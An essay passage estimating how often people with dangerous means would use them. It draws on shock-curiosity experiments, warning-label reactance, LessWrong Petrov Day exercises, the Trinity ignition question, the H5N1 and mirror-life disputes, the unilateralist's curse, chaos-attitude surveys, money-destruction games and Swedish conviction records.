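In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would accept real pain for less interesting information. Forty people watched coin flips that decided how much money they would win, and could accept low, moderate or high pain to learn a result immediately. People were willing to accept pain to know early, even though knowing early did not change what they won.

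Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, studied curiosity about death and violence. Students saw two small pictures for two seconds and chose which one to view at full size. In her first main study, the 50 students whose data she analysed chose scenes of people involved in violence or death over neutral pictures 62% of the time. The figures in her next two studies were 58% and 67%. Students chose close-ups of injuries and corpses over neutral pictures less often, 43% of the time in the first study and about 35% in the other two.

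Oosterwijk had warned everyone beforehand that the material could be shocking. These students still chose to view it, but anyone the warning put off would never have signed up, and one student who did sign up left because of discomfort. The experiments by Eder and colleagues and by Lau and colleagues have the same selection problem, because participants knew about the shocks when they agreed to take part. These studies therefore probably overstate how many people in the general population would ignore a warning.

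### Wanting what one is told not to have

The second way a warning can attract people is through what psychologists call reactance. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom, they want to restore it, and the forbidden thing becomes more appealing. *Taming the white bear* describes a prediction that reactance should be especially strong when people are told not to do something, as they are in most warnings.

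In the 1990s, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether a warning label on a violent television programme makes viewers want to watch it, which they called forbidden fruit, or puts them off, which they called tainted fruit. They found that warnings from an authoritative source were more likely to attract viewers than to repel them. Bushman later asked 900 people in five age groups, from nine-year-olds to adults, to read descriptions of programmes and rate how much they wanted to watch each one. According to his abstract, reprinted in *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012), warning labels drew people of all ages to violent programmes, but labels that described the violent content without giving advice did not.

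An overview cited in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) found that age ratings and content warnings attract children aged eight to 17 but may put off younger children.

Bushman's result suggests giving people the facts without the advice. This would also help with the first mechanism, because a precise label leaves less to find out. With dangerous knowledge, though, this approach meets the same difficulty Szilard had with chain reactions, because a detailed explanation of the danger can include much of what someone would need to cause it. A laboratory can explain in detail why a wire is dangerous, but it can't do the same for a method of making a pathogen more contagious.

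Restrictions can also provoke reactance. In 1972 Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned phosphate detergents. *Counterfinality* recounts that people smuggled the detergent in from neighbouring counties or bought it in vast quantities, and that Miami residents rated it more effective than did residents of Tampa, where it was still legal. A restriction might therefore make more people want a capability while reducing the number who can get it. But unlike a warning, a restriction can still work when people resent it, provided they cannot get around it.

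### When warnings work

Bushman measured how much people wanted to watch a violent programme, not whether they watched it. Studies of real products give a better picture of what people do. In tobacco research, graphic warnings provoke more reactance than text warnings, but the research reviewed in *Indonesian Adolescents’ Perceptions of Front-of-Package Labels on Packaged Food and Drinks* suggests that reactance has only a small influence on what smokers do, and may even go along with more attempts to quit. Smokers can be annoyed by a warning because they find it convincing.

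Backfires happen outside the laboratory, but they can be limited. In *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, researchers put health labels on vending machines in a hospital. They found that a label from a highly credible source increased sales, but only for card purchases at the machine in the emergency department. They considered three explanations, including reactance. They also suggested that people who had waited a long time to see a doctor may already have been irritated with the health service.

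Warnings seem most likely to help when the information is specific, people believe it, and they have time to think about the result, so it does not follow that warnings generally make things worse. A warning that deters half of the people who would otherwise be harmed is a great success for most products, but it may be nearly useless on a switch that ends the world and that a million people can reach, because only one of them has to ignore it.

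### From mild shocks to catastrophes

Numbers from these experiments, such as Eder's three quarters, shouldn't be applied to something much worse. The participants had good reason to think that a university would not seriously injure them, and they were right. Ethics rules capped Eder's shocks at five milliamps, for instance. A student who clicks a live pen is disregarding a warning of pain, not of death, let alone of other people's deaths. Apart from some unpleasant sounds and pictures, the harm in these studies was a brief shock, and it fell on the person who chose it. Someone who would accept that out of curiosity might well refuse to risk a stranger's hand, and how many people would deliberately harm others is a separate question.

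Some evidence suggests that people hold back as the stakes rise. Lau's participants gambled less when a shock was more likely. In Eder's third experiment, the median participant pressed the button for a mild shock 13.5 times and the one for a strong shock 5.5 times. Nobody knows how steeply this decline continues, and we can infer almost nothing from responses to mild and strong shocks about how people would act if the result were a destroyed city.

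Averages may also mislead here, because if one act is enough for catastrophe, the risk depends on the most reckless person in a very large group. Psychologists often have to exclude such people to get a stable result. Eder and colleagues checked that their findings held without the extreme cases, including a person who pressed the buttons 605 times in 15 minutes. Lau and colleagues recruited 64 people for the brain scanner and left two out of the analysis because they accepted every gamble, whatever the odds. That was reasonable, since the choices of someone who always accepts can't show what curiosity adds, and these two may simply not have minded the shock. But a study of who would press Pratchett's switch would start with people like them.

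### Buttons that many people held

Two internet communities have come closer to the situation in the cave by giving many people a button at once. On 1 April 2015, the website Reddit put up a button next to a 60-second countdown. Anyone who already had an account could press it once, and each press reset the clock. Around a million accounts pressed it before the countdown reached zero in early June. This shows that many people will press a button when they can, but it is poor evidence about warnings because Reddit had not told anyone to leave the button alone. Pressing it also kept the game going, so people who wanted to see what would happen at zero had a reason not to press.

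The exercises on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, are a better test, because disobeying did some harm to other people. They mark Petrov Day, the anniversary of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The organisers gave selected users codes that would take down the site's front page for a day, and asked the users not to enter them.

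- In 2019, 125 users held codes, and nobody used one.
- In 2020, 270 users held codes, and one of them took the page down. An account posing as the administrators had told him that several users needed to enter their codes to keep the site online.
- In 2021, 100 users of LessWrong and 100 of the Effective Altruism Forum could each take down the other community's site. Nobody did.
- In 2022, the organisers let users press anonymously and lowered the reputation needed to do so every hour. This time the page went down.

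The organisers then moved on to other formats, including a war game in 2024, which are hard to compare with the earlier years.

The user who entered his code in 2020 did so mainly because he had been deceived about what it would do, not out of curiosity or malice. A warning could only have protected the site if he had trusted it more than the message that deceived him. In the argument from numbers, p has to include the chance that somebody tricks a well-meaning person into acting, and this chance grows with the number of people who hold the means. A restriction that leaves a few hundred trusted people with access still has to guard against this kind of deception.

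From 2019 to 2021 the organisers handed out codes 595 times, and nobody used one without being tricked. That is a much better record than the pen experiment would suggest, but the recipients were trusted members of a community that takes the symbolism seriously, and they would have been pressing the button under their own names. The 2022 exercise had neither safeguard, and somebody pressed the button.

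Even the years when nobody used a code don't show that the rate is low enough. If nobody acts in 595 trials, the true chance per person could still be as high as about 1 in 200, by the usual 95% standard. That calculation treats every code as an independent trial, although some people probably held one in more than one year. Among a million people, a rate of 1 in 200 would mean 5,000 presses. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the organisers would have to hand out about three million codes and see none of them used. Even then, the result would only show how people behave when the worst outcome is losing a website for a day.

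## Do scientists and engineers hold back from dangerous experiments?

The students who clicked shock pens knew little about the devices. Scientists and engineers usually know much more about what could go wrong, but their job is also to find out what happens. Discussing the hydrogen bomb at a security hearing in 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. If most experts think this way, restricting a dangerous capability to experts protects people less than it seems to.

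### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Compton's memoir, they concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure the atmosphere would not ignite.

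Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He added that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Nautilus, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered Compton with it if he had been in Oppenheimer's place.

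The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Very hot air gives off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Teller and two colleagues set out this argument in a secret report in 1946 and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Where they did not know a number, they chose a value that made the fire more likely to spread. In one version of the calculation, for example, they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps most nitrogen nuclei from touching.

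But when the first bomb, Trinity, went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, though Compton and Oppenheimer had considered such experiments necessary. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured it in the early 1950s without being told why. Fusion turned out to be even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

Whether going ahead was reckless depends on how good the theory was in 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain, and that his only worry at Trinity was that a component he had helped design might fail. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was then promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the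 earlier risk look large by comparison. Still, his 1946 report ended with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million, a figure that has become famous. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster at all. If the figure were right, the expected number of deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people would have been about 770, not counting future generations.

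Such a figure also leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand of a serious mistake, and one in a hundred that the air would burn if the calculation was mistaken. That alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, more than three times the figure Buck reported.

Physicists did make a serious mistake about fusion a few years later. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's crew fell ill, and one of them died that September. Teller's policy of assuming the worst about each known reaction would not have helped, because it does not cover reactions that everyone has left out.

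Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but as Bostrom points out, they carried on after Germany's defeat, which came two months before Trinity. They may have stayed because of the war with Japan, loyalty to the project or curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered. The world's survival is also weak evidence of how careful they were, because if Bethe had been wrong, nobody would be left to study the case.

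### Two disputed viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US government had helped fund both projects, and the public argument began only when the teams wanted to publish.

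In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of publication answered that other scientists needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing everything. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both by the end of June.

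In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, and they later extended it to about a year. But they paused after two teams already had their results and a public row had started, so this is at best weak evidence that scientists restrain themselves unprompted.

The second dispute concerned horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct in nature. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta synthesised the virus, with money from a company that hoped to turn it into a vaccine, and published the work in January 2018. Critics said the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated four decades earlier. Evans thought governments needed to see that this was now possible. Two journals rejected the paper, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. *PLOS ONE* then accepted it after a committee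 there judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Researchers can submit a rejected paper to other journals, so only one journal has to accept it for the work to be published.

The researchers in both disputes expected their work to save lives, and many of their critics accepted that they were sincere. Nobody defended the work as a way to satisfy curiosity. The two sides disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the danger, and such disagreements can be risky even when everyone involved has good intentions.

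### One optimist is enough

Suppose ten laboratories have each made the same organism, and each must independently decide whether to release it. Releasing it would be harmful. Every laboratory wants to do good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases the organism.

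Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. The formula from the argument from numbers applies here too, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake. Nobody in the example is malicious or careless. To bring the overall risk down to 5%, each laboratory would have to be wrong only about once in 200 such decisions.

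In one model, each actor estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is below zero by the typical size of an error. A single actor then goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Even if the group's average estimate is very accurate, somebody will go ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero.

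Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few "could do little harm". The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a more ambiguous case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

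The 65% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same study, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the risk falls back to 10%. Real scientists read the same papers, so the true figure would usually lie in between.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

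The simplest safeguard is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding, although this fails when the information is itself the hazard. An actor who cannot consult the others can instead assume that their own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and ask whether the action still looks good. In one version of the model, someone who would act on any positive estimate of the action's value when alone should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error if one other person could also act, and at least the full typical error if three others could. A third safeguard is to leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. Members can still believe the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief. If six of the ten laboratories had to agree, the chance of a wrongful release would drop from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

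The main objection to such a principle is that it entrenches inaction. When anyone can block an action, each additional participant makes it more likely that a beneficial one is blocked. If release would be beneficial, each of ten laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and all ten must agree, then the group wrongly does nothing 65% of the time. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when a whole profession shares a prejudice against a new idea.

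Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and notes that an earlier version of the paper raised the possibility that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that one more general rule would only slow progress. It also argues that where caution really matters, as with weapons, the harms are widely understood and altruists who act alone are a minor part of the problem.

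Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that the pressure to conform has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first.

The objection seems right about conformity as a general rule for life. It is much weaker for irreversible acts, such as releasing something from a laboratory, because a group that waits by mistake can still go ahead later. Waiting can also do harm if it delays a vaccine. The post's claim that people already understand the harms where it matters does not fit mirror life, which some scientists worked towards for years before they saw the danger.

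### When scientists stopped

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for the research, and it resumed. Bostrom and colleagues see this as an example of scientists lifting the unilateralist's curse by creating their own procedure for deciding as a group.

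Asilomar is a limited precedent for restricting misuse. The organisers were worried about accidents and kept biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists also gave up only some months of work. The disasters they feared have not happened, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. This doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary, as some people conclude, because nobody knew in 1974 how it would turn out.

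Holding back on mirror life required more of some researchers, because they entirely gave up the goal of creating it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in a 2024 release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”*, the J. Craig Venter Institute put the capability at least a decade away.

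In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. This is a prediction, as no one has observed such an organism. British scientific advisers have noted that the reversed structure might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

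The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the 38 had wanted to build mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Common Dreams reports that she had been working on a mirror cell and "changed track" in 2023. Mirror life is the one case here where scientists openly name curiosity as a motive. In a 2025 article for Think Global Health, two of the 38 write that scientific curiosity and possible medical uses had helped draw researchers to the goal. They also write that, as far as they know, all research aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped.

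Their restraint has since gained wider support:

- In February 2025 researchers met at Asilomar again, and afterwards nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
- The US National Academies began an independent study. The scientists behind the warning also helped to plan conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.
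- In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from making them, and the Singapore conference took place on 28 September.

The details for 2026 come from a Russian-language news report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, not from the bodies themselves. It also describes a proposal by *The Economist* that countries refuse to fund the creation of mirror organisms, monitor orders for unusual biochemical components, and limit AI systems that could help.

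None of these steps binds a laboratory that disagrees. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, and *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think, even though nearly every expert opposes creating it. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Researchers want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could become long-lasting drugs, but some of those molecules would also help anyone trying to build a whole mirror cell.

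### What separates the cases

| Case | Who could act alone | How visible the danger was | Rivals feared | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | One government | A few physicists knew of it, and most thought they had ruled it out | Germany, until May 1945 | A new weapon in wartime |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | One government | Nobody foresaw the extra yield | The Soviet Union | Ground lost in an arms race |
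| H5N1, 2011–12 | Any capable laboratory | Clear, but experts disagreed about its size | Other research teams | Finished results and possible health benefits |
| Horsepox, 2018 | One laboratory and one journal | Clear, but disputed | None known | A possible vaccine |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Any of many laboratories | Uncertain, but openly discussed | Other research teams | Some months of work |
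| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Clear to most experts once they had studied it | None known | A distant goal |

How much scientists stood to lose by stopping seems to best explain their choices in these six cases. They held back when stopping meant a short delay or giving up something at least ten years away, and went ahead when it meant losing a weapon or finished results. But the cases can't show that the size of the loss was decisive, because the two in which scientists stopped also lacked a military rival. All six are also famous, so they provide little evidence of how often researchers quietly drop a dangerous idea or quietly carry one out.

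The number of people who could act alone predicts restraint less well than the unilateralist's curse implies. The 1974 agreement held even though many laboratories could have broken it, while the Trinity test went ahead with only one government deciding. The agreement probably held partly because the microbiologists knew each other and depended on the same journals and funders, so anyone who broke it risked their career. Such pressure works much less well on a private company, a secret state programme or an amateur.

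For now, the main protection against mirror life is that it is hard to make. The two scientists writing for Think Global Health say that self-restraint will not be enough, because once the technology exists it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor. The unilateralist's curse is a second reason, and it applies even when nobody means harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to do something leaves out people who could have gained the ability but chose not to because they thought it was wrong. Adamala's decision means one fewer laboratory might someday build a mirror cell, but it leaves the choice to researchers who were less worried than she was.

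## How many people would choose to cause mass harm?

The chance p that a person with the means to cause mass harm uses them in a given year has to cover both scientists who run risky experiments, usually hoping to do some good, and people who would do great harm on purpose. Nobody can directly measure how likely people are to do such harm on purpose, because no researcher can give them the means to do it. Estimates have to come from surveys, experiments in which people can harm each other for small stakes, and official records of violence. These estimates differ by a factor of several thousand.

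### Agreeing that society should burn

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe a mindset they call the need for chaos, a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. They measure it by asking people to rate their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One is "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". A third describes fantasising about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again, which comes close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

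Most people reject these statements. In a sample of 1,004 Americans, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same seven statements to 12,250 people in four countries in late 2018 and early 2019, then used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers.

| Group | Typical answers | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
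|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | Low on every statement | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | Middling on tearing down institutions, low on pointless destruction | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | Near the midpoint on every statement | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | About 6 out of 7 on every statement | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Arceneaux and colleagues think the Rebuilders want a better society and the High Chaos group are closer to nihilists. If 3% to 10% of people really enjoyed destruction for its own sake, a population of a million would contain 30,000 to 100,000 such people.

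But the statements are about feelings and opinions, not about what the person would do. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* quotes the researchers as saying their results reflect what people are motivated to think and do when alone at a computer.

### Careless and joking answers

It is also doubtful that as many as 3% to 10% of people hold these views. Some people who take online surveys for rewards click through without reading, and others find it funny to give outrageous answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of 11,114 American adults who had volunteered for online surveys. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. In all,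 18% gave an impossible or nearly impossible answer to at least one of four such questions. In an earlier Pew survey, 12% of volunteers under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Insincere survey answers matter little if a pollster wants to know whether 40% or 60% of people support something, but they can far outnumber the sincere ones when a trait is rare. Suppose that one person in 1,000 wants to destroy society, and that 5% of the rest agree with any statement in a survey. In a sample of 5,000, about five people would agree sincerely and about 250 insincerely, so the survey would show 5.1% agreeing. If the true share were one in a million, it would show 5.0%, which is too close to 5.1% to tell the two cases apart.

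Several features of the chaos data fit this explanation:

- Arceneaux and colleagues found that Medium Chaos respondents in the US and UK tended to admit that they do not take surveys seriously, and mostly set this group aside. They do not report the same about the High Chaos group, but agreeing strongly with everything is also what a careless respondent might do. In Pew's test, 7% of people answered yes to at least ten of 15 questions, many of them about unusual things.
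- YouGov ran the American and British surveys, where 5% and 3% of people were in the High Chaos group. A different company ran the Canadian and Australian ones, where the figures were 10% and 8%. The gap between the countries may really be a gap between the two companies' volunteers.
- On average, High Chaos respondents in both the US and the UK leaned further towards agreement than the Low Chaos group on all six policy statements that the researchers tested. These included halting all immigration and never using the death penalty. Several of the differences were too small to be reliable, though, and the British respondents said they were unlikely to vote, so they were not simply giving high answers to everything.
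- Young people and men were more likely to be chaos-seekers. Pew's trap questions also caught more men than women, and more people who said they were under 30. Since young men also commit a lot of real violence, this pattern fits either explanation.

In some surveys, Petersen and colleagues tried to account for people who agree with everything by adding two statements with the opposite meaning. The distribution of scores hardly changed, but this is a weak check because someone who agreed completely with all nine statements would still score 0.78 out of 1. The scale may be good enough for their purpose of explaining why some people spread hostile rumours about politicians of both parties, but it is much less suitable for counting people who would destroy a city.

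When Mercer screened out everyone who had failed a trap question, the share of respondents who said yes to almost everything fell from 7% to 1%. But 1% is still 10,000 people in a million, far more than any plausible number of would-be mass killers.

Surveys that recruit people at random by post have fewer bogus respondents. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel, with 8,248 adults. Of these, 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, but only 2% to 3% said they were very or completely willing to commit violence themselves to support or oppose the government's enforcement of its policies. Another large survey, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, also found that most people who endorsed political violence were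 unwilling to take part in it.

Even 2% of American adults is more than five million people, and far fewer than that commit political violence in a year. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier surveys put support at between 8% and 40%, although such violence is rare. It attributes the high figures to random answers from people who were not paying attention, and to questions about violence in general instead of specific acts. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Most of those who had said they supported political violence had misunderstood the question, and some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure. The conversation may have changed some people's opinions, so the study does not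 show exactly how many had misunderstood at first.

### Destroying a stranger's money

People may not do what they say they would, so economists have run experiments that let participants do real harm on a very small scale. In 2001 Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published a game in which players could reduce each other's income without gaining anything, which many researchers now call money-burning. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports that these players burned money to make incomes more equal. They may have disliked unfairness without feeling any malice.

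Abbink and Sadrieh designed a "joy-of-destruction" game to remove this motive. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in anonymous pairs and earned money by rating magazine advertisements. Both members of a pair could expect to earn the same amount. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and for no reward.

In one version, students could see exactly how much money their partner had destroyed, and they destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions. In the other version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so a student who lost money usually could not tell who was responsible. The rate rose to 39.4%. Since everyone in that version made the same number of decisions, at least 39% of the students had destroyed something at least once.

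The sample had only 20 pairs, but later research had similar results. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People destroyed other players' money in about 30% of cases, and less often when others could observe them. In the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, they also did it less often when they had to pay. The researchers found no sign that journals had favoured studies with high rates of destruction.

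Abbink and Sadrieh think their students enjoyed being nasty. They also suggest that the students may instead have expected their partners to destroy money and decided to do so first. That motive is still hostile, but it would be less likely to lead anyone to attack strangers who posed no threat.

The 39.4% figure is not a sound estimate of p, because the students could take at most 80 cents from someone who had just earned it by looking at advertisements, and the rules allowed it. The change in the rate when students could hide what they had done is more useful. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a related effect in a game where destroying the other player's money had a cost. People did it significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. A weapon whose effects look like an accident or a natural outbreak might therefore tempt more people than a bomb, because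 they could hope to escape blame and might also feel less to blame.

### What conviction records show

Criminal records concern acts with real victims, and the best ones cover whole populations. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed all 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who still lived there at 15. It counted their convictions from 1973 to 2004 for crimes such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not for sexual offences.

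| Violent convictions | People | Share of population | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The people in the last row averaged about 170 times as many violent convictions as the average person. So the formula's assumption that everyone has the same p is badly wrong for ordinary violence, and probably wrong for mass violence too.

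Background checks would be less useful than this concentration suggests, because Falk and colleagues could identify the small group that does most of the harm only after its members had offended repeatedly. A weapon that needs only one use could do its harm at the first offence. The 93,642 people with any violent conviction had 234,383 between them, so 40% of the convictions were somebody's first. Preventing every violent crime by people who already had such a conviction would still have left that 40%. Convictions for other offences would have given some warning, but about 41% of the people with one or two violent convictions had none for theft, drugs or traffic offences.

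Averaged over the follow-up period, the total comes to roughly one violent conviction per 200 people per year. Killing is much rarer. Falk and colleagues cite half a million homicide deaths worldwide in 2000, or about one for every 12,000 people alive. That rate is useful for estimating p because almost everyone has the means to kill one person, such as a kitchen knife, so a shortage of weapons doesn't explain why the rate is low.

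### Trusted people with lethal means

Airline pilots are a harder test of vetting. Airlines check their health and training, then give them the means to kill everyone on board. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, and nobody survived. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

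One such crash shows that p is not zero among vetted people. Estimating a rate would require counting deliberate crashes and the years that pilots have worked, and investigators do not always agree on whether a crash was deliberate. As with the LessWrong codes, even three million pilot-years without a case would not rule out a true rate of one in a million. A pilot who mainly wants to die also kills the passengers, but may have quite different motives from someone who mainly wants to kill.

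Attempts by terrorists and cults to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are evidence of intent to cause mass harm, but they are hard to convert into a share of the population. Aum Shinrikyo would count once, although its attempt took a whole organisation. Some groups probably gave up before anyone noticed them, so the number of known attempts is only a minimum. As with the record of attacks, a low number could also mean either that few people are motivated or that few are capable.

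### Why the figures are so far apart

| What people did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Destroyed a little of a stranger's money when they could hide it | 39.4% of decisions |
| Destroyed a little of a stranger's money openly | 8.5% of decisions |
| Agreed strongly with every chaos statement | 3% to 10% of people |
| Said they were very willing to commit violence over government policy | 2% to 3% of people |
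| Received a conviction for violence in Sweden | About 1 per 200 people per year |
| Killed someone | About 1 death per 12,000 people per year |

These figures differ partly because some count decisions, some count people and some count events in a year, but mostly because the acts are so different. Agreeing with a statement takes a second and hurts nobody. Destroying 80 cents hurts somebody only slightly, and the experimenter has given permission. Someone who commits assault risks prison and a victim who fights back, and most people find assault repugnant.

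Someone who plans to kill thousands of people must also keep wanting to do it for weeks or years while buying materials, failing, and trying again. Many killings happen in a burst of anger that would pass long before the killer could grow a pathogen. During a long project, the attacker may become ill, fall in love, tell someone who calls the police, or lose interest.

The value of p therefore depends partly on the capability. A new tool that shortens a year's work to an afternoon makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and it also lets people act on moods that would otherwise have passed. The games support this, since people destroyed more when it was free than when it was costly, so an estimate of p from a time when attacks were difficult may be too low once a tool makes them easy.

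### A range for p

Any range for p involves judgement, but a defensible one for people who have the means is about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million per year.

The upper figure amounts to one would-be mass killer for every eight homicides. That seems high, because many homicides come out of quarrels, robberies and feuds, and few of those killers would want to kill thousands of strangers. At the lower figure, about 80 people worldwide would cause mass harm each year if everyone had the means. A much lower number is hard to defend, because people already carry out suicide bombings and mass shootings with ordinary weapons.

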